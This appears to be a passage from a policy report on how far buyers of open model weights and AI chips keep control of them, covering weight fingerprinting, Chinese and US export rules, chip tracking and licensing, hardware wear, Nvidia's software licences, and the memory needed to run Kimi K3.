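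Permission is hard to enforce because the model runs on the user's machine, where a skilled user can watch the computation. If an ordinary program checks for permission before running the model, the user can remove the check. *OML* considers several stronger defences. Scrambling the program makes it harder to read but rarely stops a patient attacker. The sealed hardware used in confidential computing works better but limits the model to approved machines. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data it cannot read, would be the most secure but is far too slow for large models.

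*OML* also offers a more modest version for immediate use. Before release, the developer fine-tunes the model to give specific odd replies to certain odd questions, and keeps both secret. If a company later sells access to the model without paying, the developer can ask the service one of the questions and recognise the reply. Users would also deposit money that they forfeit if caught. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery and colleagues (2025) hid more than 24,000 such question-and-reply pairs, or fingerprints, in a model with 8 billion weights without making it noticeably worse.

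Fingerprints detect misuse but do not prevent it. The developer can check for them by querying a public service, but not a model on a private network, and further training may erase some of them. A developer who finds a match must then go to court or claim the deposit, which again works only against somebody it can identify. If the full scheme ever succeeded, its users would in effect have hosted access, but on hardware they had paid for themselves.

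### The library and its new owner

Most people who download model weights get them from Hugging Face, an American company that runs the largest public library of AI models. Developers upload weights there, and anyone can download them, though for some models, including Llama, users must first accept the licence and give their contact details. Either Hugging Face or the developer can remove a model's page. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its pages, including the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. Programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working until their owners pointed them to a copy uploaded by another user.

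The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. Nvidia has a good reason to keep that promise, because wider use of open models can increase demand for its chips (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The purchase gives Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, influence over where people find models, what the site recommends and which hardware its tools support best. It does not bring the library under a new government, since both companies are American and Washington could already give orders to Hugging Face.

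Alibaba runs a rival library, ModelScope, and people can share weights over BitTorrent without a library. The practical risk for a holder is losing access to models it has not yet downloaded, and those are also the models a government could practically keep from it.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Until then, Chinese developers had been the main suppliers of strong open-weight models to the rest of the world. In July, according to The Wire China, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, some as strict as a ban on public release.

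The draft would require a licence to export the "core technology" of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026) lists three tests, any one of which would make a model subject to this requirement: at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export. Separate entries would restrict the export of models trained on "important data" and ban it for those trained on "core data", two categories in Chinese law for information that the state considers sensitive.

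The test based on training operations covered no models at first. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The parameter test covered four models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

The gap between the two tests comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. The name of that Qwen model indicates 2.4 trillion weights, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each active weight and each token (a word or part of one). To reach 10^26 operations, Alibaba would have to train the model on

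10^26 / (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14 tokens,

or 175 trillion, nearly five times the 36 trillion it reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025. A test of size catches such a model and a test of effort misses it. Developers can also stay just under 2 trillion parameters on purpose, as ChinaTalk observes.

The top-ten test is the vaguest. It covers overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and how often people use a model, and the draft names no ranking body. Rankings disagree, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model needs a licence.

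The treatment of a model would also depend on how it reaches foreigners:

| How a foreign user gets a model above the thresholds | Treatment under the draft | Who could cut it off later |
|---|---|---|
| Through an app or API run from China | Outside the controls | The provider, or Beijing through the provider |
| On servers abroad | An export that needs a licence | Whoever runs the servers |
| As weights not yet public | A licence, perhaps an automatic one | Beijing before release, nobody in China afterwards |
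| As weights already public | Exempt | Nobody in China, once the user has saved a copy |

The Chinese draft would not require a licence for hosted access, which Beijing can end at any time, but would require one for forms of access it may be unable to revoke. The US order against Claude Fable 5 in June treated hosted access itself as an export. Washington wanted to keep foreigners from using a model, while the Chinese draft lets them use it but tries to keep the technology in China. China's commerce ministry also cited misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

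The exemption for technology already in the public domain does not cover the weights of a new open-weight model, because they have not yet been published. The ministry has offered "automatic authorization" for open-source technology, with immediate clearance once the developer files. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute whom Shivam cites, said it was unclear what that would mean in practice. If every filing succeeds, little would change for foreign users, but the filing requirement would give the ministry an opportunity to refuse later. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

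The draft had apparently not become law by early December. Comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls the changes proposed. One part took effect at once, however, and since 16 October exporters have had to register before they transfer any listed technology abroad, even under deals already in progress. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's note to clients, gives the licensing of model weights as an example and warns companies not to treat the proposed exemptions as already in force.

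Developers began changing their releases before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since a company earns more from a model that customers can only rent. ChinaTalk notes that the draft could also temporarily encourage companies to publish models sooner, because anything published before the rules become final would be exempt.

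No version of the rules would retrieve the Qwen and DeepSeek files that people abroad already have. The draft does not require foreigners to stop using them, and China's commerce ministry has no practical way to make someone in France delete a file. It has more influence over a German carmaker with factories in China, which might well comply with a quiet request.

The United States made the same distinction when it tried to control weights. Its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which the government rescinded that May, covered the weights of advanced models but exempted those that developers had made public, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains. A Japanese company with a saved copy of DeepSeek V3 can keep using it even if Beijing tries to cut off access, as long as the company has working chips, but it has no guarantee of getting DeepSeek's next model.

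## Chips that others can still restrict

A saved copy of a model is useless without chips to run it, and buying a chip gives its owner less independence than downloading a model. Suppose a Malaysian company owns 1,000 H100s, Nvidia processors launched in 2022 and used in many of the world's AI data centres. The company bought them in 2025, without needing an American licence, and keeps them in a rented hall in Johor, Malaysia. Nvidia, the US government, the Malaysian government and the building's operator can all still restrict what the company does with them.

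### The maker

An H100 needs firmware, the low-level program that starts the chip and manages its memory, power and security. The chip accepts only firmware that Nvidia has digitally signed. This stops hackers from installing a doctored version, but the owner can't install its own either, so the Johor company relies on Nvidia for every firmware fix. Nvidia also writes the drivers and sets the licence terms for much of the software that runs on top of them.

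If Nvidia stopped dealing with the company, the chips would keep running the same software. Problems would arise later, when someone found a security hole that only Nvidia could fix, or when a new model needed a newer driver.

A maker can also use firmware and drivers to limit what a chip does. In February 2021 Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers that detected Ethereum cryptocurrency mining and roughly halved its speed, to stop miners from buying up the cards. A few weeks later Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit, and miners installed it. Nvidia had announced this limit before anyone bought the card. To impose a limit on chips it had already sold, it would have to get their owners to install an update, and some would refuse or sue.

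The maker also has some influence through repairs, though it takes effect more slowly. An H100's memory sits in the same package as its processor, so a technician can't replace it as easily as the memory in a desktop computer. Owners normally send a faulty unit back through the server's manufacturer. But in July 2025 journalists found about a dozen small companies in China that repaired Nvidia AI chips which US rules barred from sale there. One in Shenzhen claimed to handle up to 500 a month. Such workshops can fix fans, circuit boards and some memory faults, but they can't make a new processor.

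### The exporting state

The Johor company's chips were made in Taiwan, but the US government claims authority over them because of the American technology behind them. That authority still applies after the chips are sold, even if somebody builds them into a foreign-made server.

On 19 November 2026 a new US rule extended these controls to cover who uses a chip as well as who receives it. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips had been renting time on them in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would keep such arrangements from circumventing existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Under its main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than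 12,000,000 units of computing power (National Law Review, 2026). The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places.

The unit is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold therefore comes to

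12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 759 chips,

or about 95 servers of the usual eight-chip design. Newer chips reach it sooner. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so some 330 of them are enough. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, and the rule therefore catches a lot of much smaller work. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the earlier AI Diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

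The rule also applies to chips already in place. Suppose the Johor company has so far rented its H100s to Malaysian banks and now wants to rent 800 of them to a games developer in Shanghai. Although the chips would stay where they are and keep the same owner, the rule counts a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", so the company needs permission from Washington first. It would need that permission even if it had bought the chips second-hand, since, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies whether or not the present holder took part in the original export.

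Renting out 700 chips would keep the company below the threshold, but the data centre that houses them might still exceed it. WilmerHale reads the rule to mean that BIS adds up the access that all restricted companies receive at one data centre, or across linked centres that share their workloads. If another tenant already rents 100 H100s to a firm in Beijing, the two contracts together exceed the threshold, though the tenants may not know about each other's contracts. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as the one that picks the next video in an app, if someone reports the arrangement to BIS.

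The rule doesn't let the US government switch a chip off. If the Johor company ignored it, the H100s would keep running, and Washington would have to pressure the company with penalties or by refusing it more chips. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text as quoted by Morrison Foerster. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, an exporter must also treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping anything.

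The company would feel that pressure because it will need more chips. The same rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is American and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. It also covers transfers within those countries, so the Johor company would need a US licence to sell its H100s to another Malaysian company.

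There is some doubt about whether BIS has the authority to do all this, since it used to treat cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it this authority but which Congress has not passed. A data centre could challenge the rule in court, but in the meantime it would have to comply or risk losing its supplies. The doubt may also be temporary, since CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that even Nvidia now supports legislation to give the rule a firm legal basis.

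Policy towards buyers in China itself changed direction within the year. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that licences for certain chips would be refused and introduced case-by-case review. Nvidia sold some H200 chips to China under such licences, then told investors in November that it had stopped. A Chinese company that bought H200s in the spring still has them, but it may not be able to buy more to expand or replace them.

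### Finding a chip

To enforce rules about where chips may go, a government has to know where they are. One way to find out is to time a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives t milliseconds after the question, the chip is at most

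d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres

away. If a server in Singapore gets an answer from the Johor company's chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres. Had somebody smuggled it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the answer would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up light to make it seem nearer.

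Cables don't run straight, and network equipment adds delays, so the estimate is rough. According to TechSpot, the former engineer Tim Fist expects it to identify the country the chip is in. A thief who extracted the signing key could have another machine respond in the chip's place. A chip with no network connection can't respond, which may raise suspicion about its location but doesn't reveal it.

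The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for AI chips sent abroad. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), required location verification within 180 days of becoming law. In June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) revised the bill to give the Commerce Department a year and a choice of methods. The department could accept timed signals, inspections at the customer's site, or periodic statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. The revised text exempts chips inside the United States and chips not intended for AI data centres, and does not require hardware changes.

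In March 2026 the chip companies' trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account and never gave him anything in writing, but its later conduct supports him. On 30 November it announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that can show which chips a customer has and where they are. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on the customer's servers reads data about the chips, without changing anything, and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. TechRadar's *Buying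 Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer who refuses.

The Chip Security Act would let officials locate a chip but not disable it. The June text says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only inside an approved area.) This clause keeps the Act itself from ordering a kill switch, but another clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. The department would also have to study stronger measures against unauthorised use within two years and then annually for three more. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, therefore slightly overstates the case when it concludes that the bill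 "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A later government would still need a legal basis to require one, but it would already be able to locate the chips.

### Chips that need permission to run

In 2025, Foster told Reuters that he wanted to track chips and keep them from starting up without a proper licence. The bill covered only the tracking. Infobae, citing an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review, reports that he will introduce the licensing part next year. Each advanced processor would need an operating licence and would have to verify it before going online.

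In *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) proposed that every advanced AI chip contain a secure module that checks for a current licence. An authority would renew the licence as long as the owner kept to agreed terms, and the chip would slow down or stop if the licence lapsed. They thought much of the necessary technology was already common in consumer devices but would need years of further work to withstand a determined state.

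*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a maker could deliver as a firmware update. A regulator signs a licence for a particular chip, and the chip's firmware checks the signature and stops working once the licence expires. The design needs three security features, which public documents suggest the H100 already has. The chip must reject firmware that its maker has not signed, or the owner could remove the check. It must also block a return to older firmware that lacks the check. It also needs protected memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, so that an owner can't reuse an expired licence.

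Petrie calls this offline licensing because the chip needs no network connection. An employee can carry the licence into a sealed building on a memory stick. An air gap would therefore protect the Johor company only until its current licence expired. With 90-day licences, its retained capability against the licensing authority would be 100% for up to 90 days and 0% after that. Under section 744.24, by contrast, the authority can only cut off the company's supply of new chips and wait.

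If the company declined the update, its existing H100s would stay free of the check but would also miss any later security fix that came in the same firmware. The company could not avoid a check built into new chips at the factory. Petrie concedes that someone with physical access to a chip might defeat a firmware check, although the equipment could be expensive and the attack hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

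Nvidia opposes building off switches into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that such a switch is a permanent weakness, because criminals and hostile states would look for it too and the owner could not remove it. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and would have kept spare keys to. Researchers found flaws in its design, and customers did not want it.

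Anyone who stole the authority's signing key, or made a bad mistake with it, might stop a very large number of chips, including those in hospitals. Nvidia's firmware key already poses a similar danger, since a thief could use it to sign an update that made chips useless, although victims would still have to install it. Operating licences would be worse in one respect, because a chip would stop even if its owner did nothing.

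Foreign buyers may object more to who owns the switch than to its flaws. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip designed to stay within US limits on sales to China, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. The Decoder reports that Nvidia vehemently denies having any backdoors, and no one has publicly shown that the H20 contains one. But a buyer cannot easily check, because much of the firmware is secret. If American chips came with operating licences, governments that already distrust Washington would have a strong reason to buy elsewhere.

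Some buyers must choose between a licensed chip and no chip. Petrie suggests that makers could sell licensed chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude, and under the June version of the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would consider whether it could relax some controls for chips with security mechanisms. A company that needs computing power this year might reasonably accept a chip that the US government could stop from working, as long as it does not count that chip as irrevocable.

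### The defence bill

Congress seemed close to passing the Chip Security Act and two related measures in early December 2026. All three were in the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on military policy. According to people who spoke to the reporter Eastland, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to keep them in the final text, and he was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. The negotiators had made few changes. As of 4 December they had not released the text, which still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. The three measures had good prospects because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. President Trump had not publicly endorsed them by late November, although his officials had worked on parts of the wording, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher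 China export controls in defense bill*.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules, making it harder for a later president to loosen them. The White House added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres. If these provisions become law, they may remove much of the doubt about section 744.24.

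The Match Act, which concerns the machines that make chips, would have American officials negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then direct the government to apply US controls to foreign companies. Its targets include ASML, a Dutch company whose scanners print circuit patterns on silicon, and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. An earlier draft would have banned such companies from maintaining restricted machines already in China. The current draft would let them do so with American permission. A Chinese factory would then be in much the same position as the Johor company, because it would own its scanners but need American permission to have them repaired. The law could also slow China's chip industry, which would leave the Johor company with fewer alternative suppliers if Nvidia or the US government cut it off.

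### The country and the building

Malaysia has the most direct physical power over the H100s. Its police can enter the hall and its courts can order a seizure, but a government seldom has to go that far, because it can also withhold permits or electricity.

This has already happened to cryptocurrency miners. In 2021 the Chinese authorities banned mining, and power companies in several provinces cut the miners off. Many shipped their machines abroad, often to Kazakhstan. In January 2022 Kazakhstan was short of electricity, and its grid operator cut off the miners there for the rest of the month. The miners owned their machines outright, and no foreign supplier had restricted their use. Some miners stayed in China and hid. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that about a fifth of the world's Bitcoin mining was back in China within months of the ban. Small sites can hide,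 but 1,000 H100s draw about 700 kilowatts before cooling, which is difficult to conceal from an electricity company.

New sites are more exposed than existing ones, because they still need the state's approval. A law that Trump signed on 3 December 2026 speeds up permits for American energy and infrastructure projects. Neenan (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* that it also requires new data centres to have a plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or to build their own power supply. On-site generators would make an owner less dependent on the grid, but they need fuel and their own permits.

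The remote-access rule also gives the building's operator a new reason to lock a tenant out. To keep its own suppliers, the operator may have to show who uses the computing power there, so it will ask its tenants. If the Johor company refused to name its customers, the operator might end the lease before any government asked it to. The company could reduce this risk by owning its building or by splitting its chips between two landlords.

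### Wear without spares

A holder who keeps on good terms with the landlord and the host country but can't buy replacements will lose the chips to wear. Public figures on how fast this happens are scarce. The best known come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. They traced 148 of these to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. If each of those 220 faults hit a different chip, the yearly rate would be

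(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9%.

At that rate the Johor company's 1,000 chips would shrink to 1,000 × 0.91^5 ≈ 624 after five years.

But the Llama figures count interruptions, not all of which permanently disable a chip. Technicians can often restart a chip after a memory error and keep using it, so 9% is probably too high for permanent losses from this cause. Meta did not report how many of the 220 faults led to a chip being scrapped. The table compares the 9% with an illustrative rate of 3%.

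| Chips lost for good each year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 910 | 754 | 624 |
| 3% | 970 | 913 | 859 |

Interruptions matter most in training, where thousands of chips work in step and one fault can halt them all. Meta's team still kept the training run productive more than 90% of the time by saving progress often and restarting quickly. A company that only runs finished models would be affected less, because when one server fails, the others can keep answering requests.

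A constant yearly failure rate is also a simplification. Chips can fail early from manufacturing defects or later as parts age, and a shared defect can make many fail close together. The American supercomputer Titan, which ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, needed three rounds of rework on them, including one that involved the circuit boards. An owner without access to the maker could have lost a large part of the machine to the circuit board fault alone.

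Losing one chip can also reduce the company's capacity by more than a thousandth. Large models usually run across all eight chips of a server, and if one fails, the other seven may not have enough memory for the model. Technicians can move working chips from one damaged server to another if someone on staff knows how.

If 9% of its chips failed each year, the company would need about 450 spares to keep 1,000 chips running for five years, or about 150 if 3% failed, assuming that chips in storage don't deteriorate. Since November 2026 it has needed an American licence to bring spares into Malaysia.

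## The software and machines needed to run a model

A spare chip is useful only to someone who has the software to run it. Suppose the translator in Lyon now works for a law firm that has downloaded Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and runs it on its own Nvidia chips. When she sends the model a contract, programs from several makers help produce the reply, and the firm holds them under very different licences.

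### From the power switch to the answer

When somebody turns the machine on, the firmware starts each chip, and the operating system then loads the driver. The serving program, which at this firm is vLLM, starts last. It copies the weights from disk into the chips' memory and waits for requests.

vLLM splits the contract into tokens and calls on the numerical libraries for jobs such as multiplying large tables of numbers. On Nvidia chips, the most important ones belong to CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its processors. The libraries hand the work to the driver, and the driver hands it to the chips, which combine the tokens with the weights and calculate how likely each possible next token is. vLLM picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply ends. It then turns the tokens back into words and sends them to the translator's screen.

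| Layer | Maker | Licence | Does a saved copy work offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Nvidia | Proprietary | Yes, on Nvidia chips |
| Driver | Nvidia | Mostly proprietary | Yes, on chips it recognises |
| Numerical libraries | Nvidia (CUDA) | Proprietary | Yes, with a suitable driver |
| Serving program | The vLLM project | Apache 2.0 | Yes, for model designs it supports |
| Weights | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 License | Yes |

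The firm can still depend on the internet by accident. The usual command for starting K3 gives only the model's name, and vLLM downloads the files from Hugging Face if it cannot find them on the machine. The command also allows vLLM to run code that comes with the weights. Unlike the weights, that code could contact an outside server, so somebody at the firm should read it. At K3's launch, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the software worked only as a Docker image, which bundles a program with its libraries but not the driver. The firm should save the weights, the code, the image and the driver's installer, then unplug the network cable and restart everything to check that nothing is missing.

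### Nvidia's terms

The firm's rights are strongest at the top of the stack. vLLM and its main rival, SGLang, use the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable. llama.cpp, which let people run the leaked LLaMA models on laptops, uses the MIT licence. Anyone may copy, repair and share these programs.

Nvidia gives away much less. It has published the source code for the part of its driver that runs inside Linux, but not for the firmware or most of CUDA. Its driver licence is "revocable" and ends automatically, without notice, if the user breaks any term or joins a lawsuit against the company over the software. The user must then stop using the driver and destroy every copy. The licence also forbids data centres from using the drivers for Nvidia's cheaper gaming cards, which rules out one way of saving money.

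NVIDIA's *EULA* (2025), the licence for the CUDA software development kit (SDK), lets the company end the agreement if it "decides to no longer provide the SDK in a country" or if it considers continued use no longer commercially viable. The user must then destroy all copies and, if Nvidia asks, confirm this in writing. Keeping an older release does not avoid the problem, because the licence for CUDA 12.8 from NVIDIA (2024) contains the same clause. The current agreement caps Nvidia's liability at $10. By contrast, a user who suggests an improvement to CUDA gives Nvidia a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use the suggestion.

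If Nvidia withdrew CUDA from France, the law firm could technically keep producing translations with its saved copy. But a law firm could hardly ignore a duty to delete software, so it would lose all lawful use of the copy even though it still worked fully. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason not to use the clause, since customers elsewhere would start looking for other chips, but that would count for little against an order from the US government.

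### AMD and Huawei

Switching away from Nvidia means replacing software as well as chips. Programmers speed up models with kernels, small programs that run on the chip, and a kernel written in Nvidia's CUDA does not run on an AMD processor. A translation layer such as ZLUDA can make some compiled CUDA programs work on other chips, but Nvidia's licence forbids users to reverse engineer CUDA's output for that purpose. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* suggests that the clause was aimed at ZLUDA and perhaps at Chinese chip makers.

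The safer method is to rewrite the kernels. AMD has its own platform, ROCm, which is mostly open source. Huawei has CANN for its Ascend chips, and said in August 2025 that it would make the code open source. Some developers write kernels in Triton, an open-source language that works on both Nvidia and AMD chips. vLLM has fast CUDA kernels for K3 on some Nvidia chips and uses Triton elsewhere. It could run K3 on eight of AMD's MI355X chips from the day Moonshot published the weights. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a setup guide for the model, also links to instructions for Huawei's chips and to a separate version of the weights for them.

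Moving to another maker's chips can introduce new faults. The guide warns that two settings on AMD chips can conflict and corrupt the model's output without an error message. It also notes that the AMD image from launch day lacks fixes that one of the faster set-ups needs. A firm that had saved that image and then lost contact with the developers would have to find and repair such faults itself.

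It is also harder to make a model run fast on other chips than to make it run at all. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, describes raising the model's speed for a single user from 44.3 to 112.5 tokens a second. Kernels that Nvidia supplied or helped write account for about 10 of the 68 extra tokens a second. Faster communication between chips added almost 28, but much of that work relies on Nvidia's own connections between processors. A team moving SGLang to other chips would have to find another way to gain that speed.

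AMD is also an American company, so a French firm that switches to it becomes less dependent on Nvidia but no less dependent on the US government. Switching to Huawei's chips would reduce the firm's dependence on the US government, but in May 2025 that government warned that using certain Ascend chips could breach US export rules.

### When a saved stack is too old

A copy of vLLM from early 2026 still runs the models it ran then, but it cannot run K3. In most earlier models, each layer stores a record for every token it has processed and never changes that record. Serving programs reuse these records, so if two people ask questions about the same contract, the program can process the contract just once.

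K3 works this way in only 24 of its 93 layers. In the other 69, it keeps a summary of fixed size and overwrites it after each token, which saves a lot of memory on long texts. But once the summary includes the first person's question, the program cannot recover the earlier version that ended with the contract and reuse it for the second person, so it has to save snapshots along the way and decide which ones to keep. The developers of both vLLM and SGLang had to rebuild their memory management for this and wrote new kernels for other parts of the design.

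The lower layers of software may need replacing too. The Docker image for K3 requires CUDA 13 and a driver from Nvidia's 580 series or later. Someone with an older driver has to upgrade it or build vLLM from source code. Upgrading may be impossible on an old chip, because CUDA 13.0 can no longer compile programs for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, according to Blockchain.News' *NVIDIA Announces Future CUDA Toolkit Support Changes Impacting Older GPU Architectures*. Conversely, a driver written before a chip existed does not recognise it.

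If Nvidia stopped supplying the law firm, the firm might therefore still be able to run later models on its existing machines, as long as somebody kept writing software that worked with the last driver it had saved. It would have more difficulty if it bought newer chips second-hand and couldn't get their drivers.

### Fitting 2.8 trillion weights into memory

A model answers at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory built into the chips. Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in 4 bits, or half a byte, each:

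2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

A standard server has eight chips. With H200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100, it has 8 × 141 gigabytes of memory, or 1.13 terabytes. That is too little to hold K3, even before counting the additional memory needed to run it.

The actual files are larger still. The cloud company Hyperstack measured them at 1,560.94 gigabytes. The 4-bit format, MXFP4, puts weights in blocks of 32 and stores an extra 8-bit number for each block, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Most of the rest presumably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot keeps at higher precision. Eight B200s have about 1.44 terabytes of memory in total, which would be enough if the simple estimate were right, but Spheron, another cloud company, reports that K3 fails to load on them.

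| Chips | Total memory | Can it hold K3? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H200 | 1.13 TB | No |
| 8 B200 | 1.44 TB | No |
| 16 H200 | 2.26 TB | Yes |
| 8 B300 | 2.30 TB | Yes, barely |
| 32 H100 | 2.56 TB | Yes |
| 16 B200 | 2.88 TB | Yes |

The chips also need memory to store the conversation. By LMSYS's figures, the 24 layers that keep a record of every token need about 27 kilobytes per token. K3 accepts texts of about a million tokens, which would take 27 gigabytes. Each of the eight chips usually keeps its own copy, bringing the total to 216 gigabytes. Eight B300s have about 740 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for three texts of that length and little else. LMSYS offers a way to divide a single copy among the chips, so better software can partly make up for a shortage of memory.

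According to Spheron, K3 needs at least 32 H100s, so the company in Johor could run at most 31 copies on its 1,000 chips. The copies would also run more slowly than one would expect from that many chips. Thunder Compute, which also rents out chips, says H100s and H200s cannot calculate directly in K3's 4-bit format and must convert the weights as they go.

### What quantisation costs

Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantisation. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for training, K3 would take 5.6 terabytes. MXFP4 allows only fifteen values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The chip multiplies each value by the number stored for its block. If that number is 1, a weight of 2.4 is rounded to 2 and a weight of 5.1 to 6. A single rounding error hardly affects the model's answers, but trillions of them can make the answers worse.

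The loss of accuracy depends a lot on the method. Kurtic and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and found practically no loss with 8-bit floating-point numbers and a 1–3% loss with well-tuned 8-bit integers. Storing the weights as 4-bit integers did about as well as the 8-bit methods. But Egiazarian and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, found that converting a finished model to MXFP4 severely reduced accuracy, because the scaling number for each block can only be a power of two.

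Moonshot AI simulated the rounding during training, starting when it trained the model on example answers, so that the weights could adjust to it, according to *Kimi K3*, the model's description page. The page compares K3 with rival models but not with a 16-bit version of itself, so it doesn't show how much performance is lost by using 4 bits. This omission matters less because the weights people download are already in the 4-bit format, and K3's published scores presumably reflect any loss.

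A holder with eight H200s could try to shrink K3 to about 2 bits per weight, or roughly 0.7 terabytes. The published scores would then be a poor guide to the model's performance. The law firm would need to test the smaller version on contracts for which it already had good translations, checking especially for missing negatives and wrong figures.

### Paying for an idle machine

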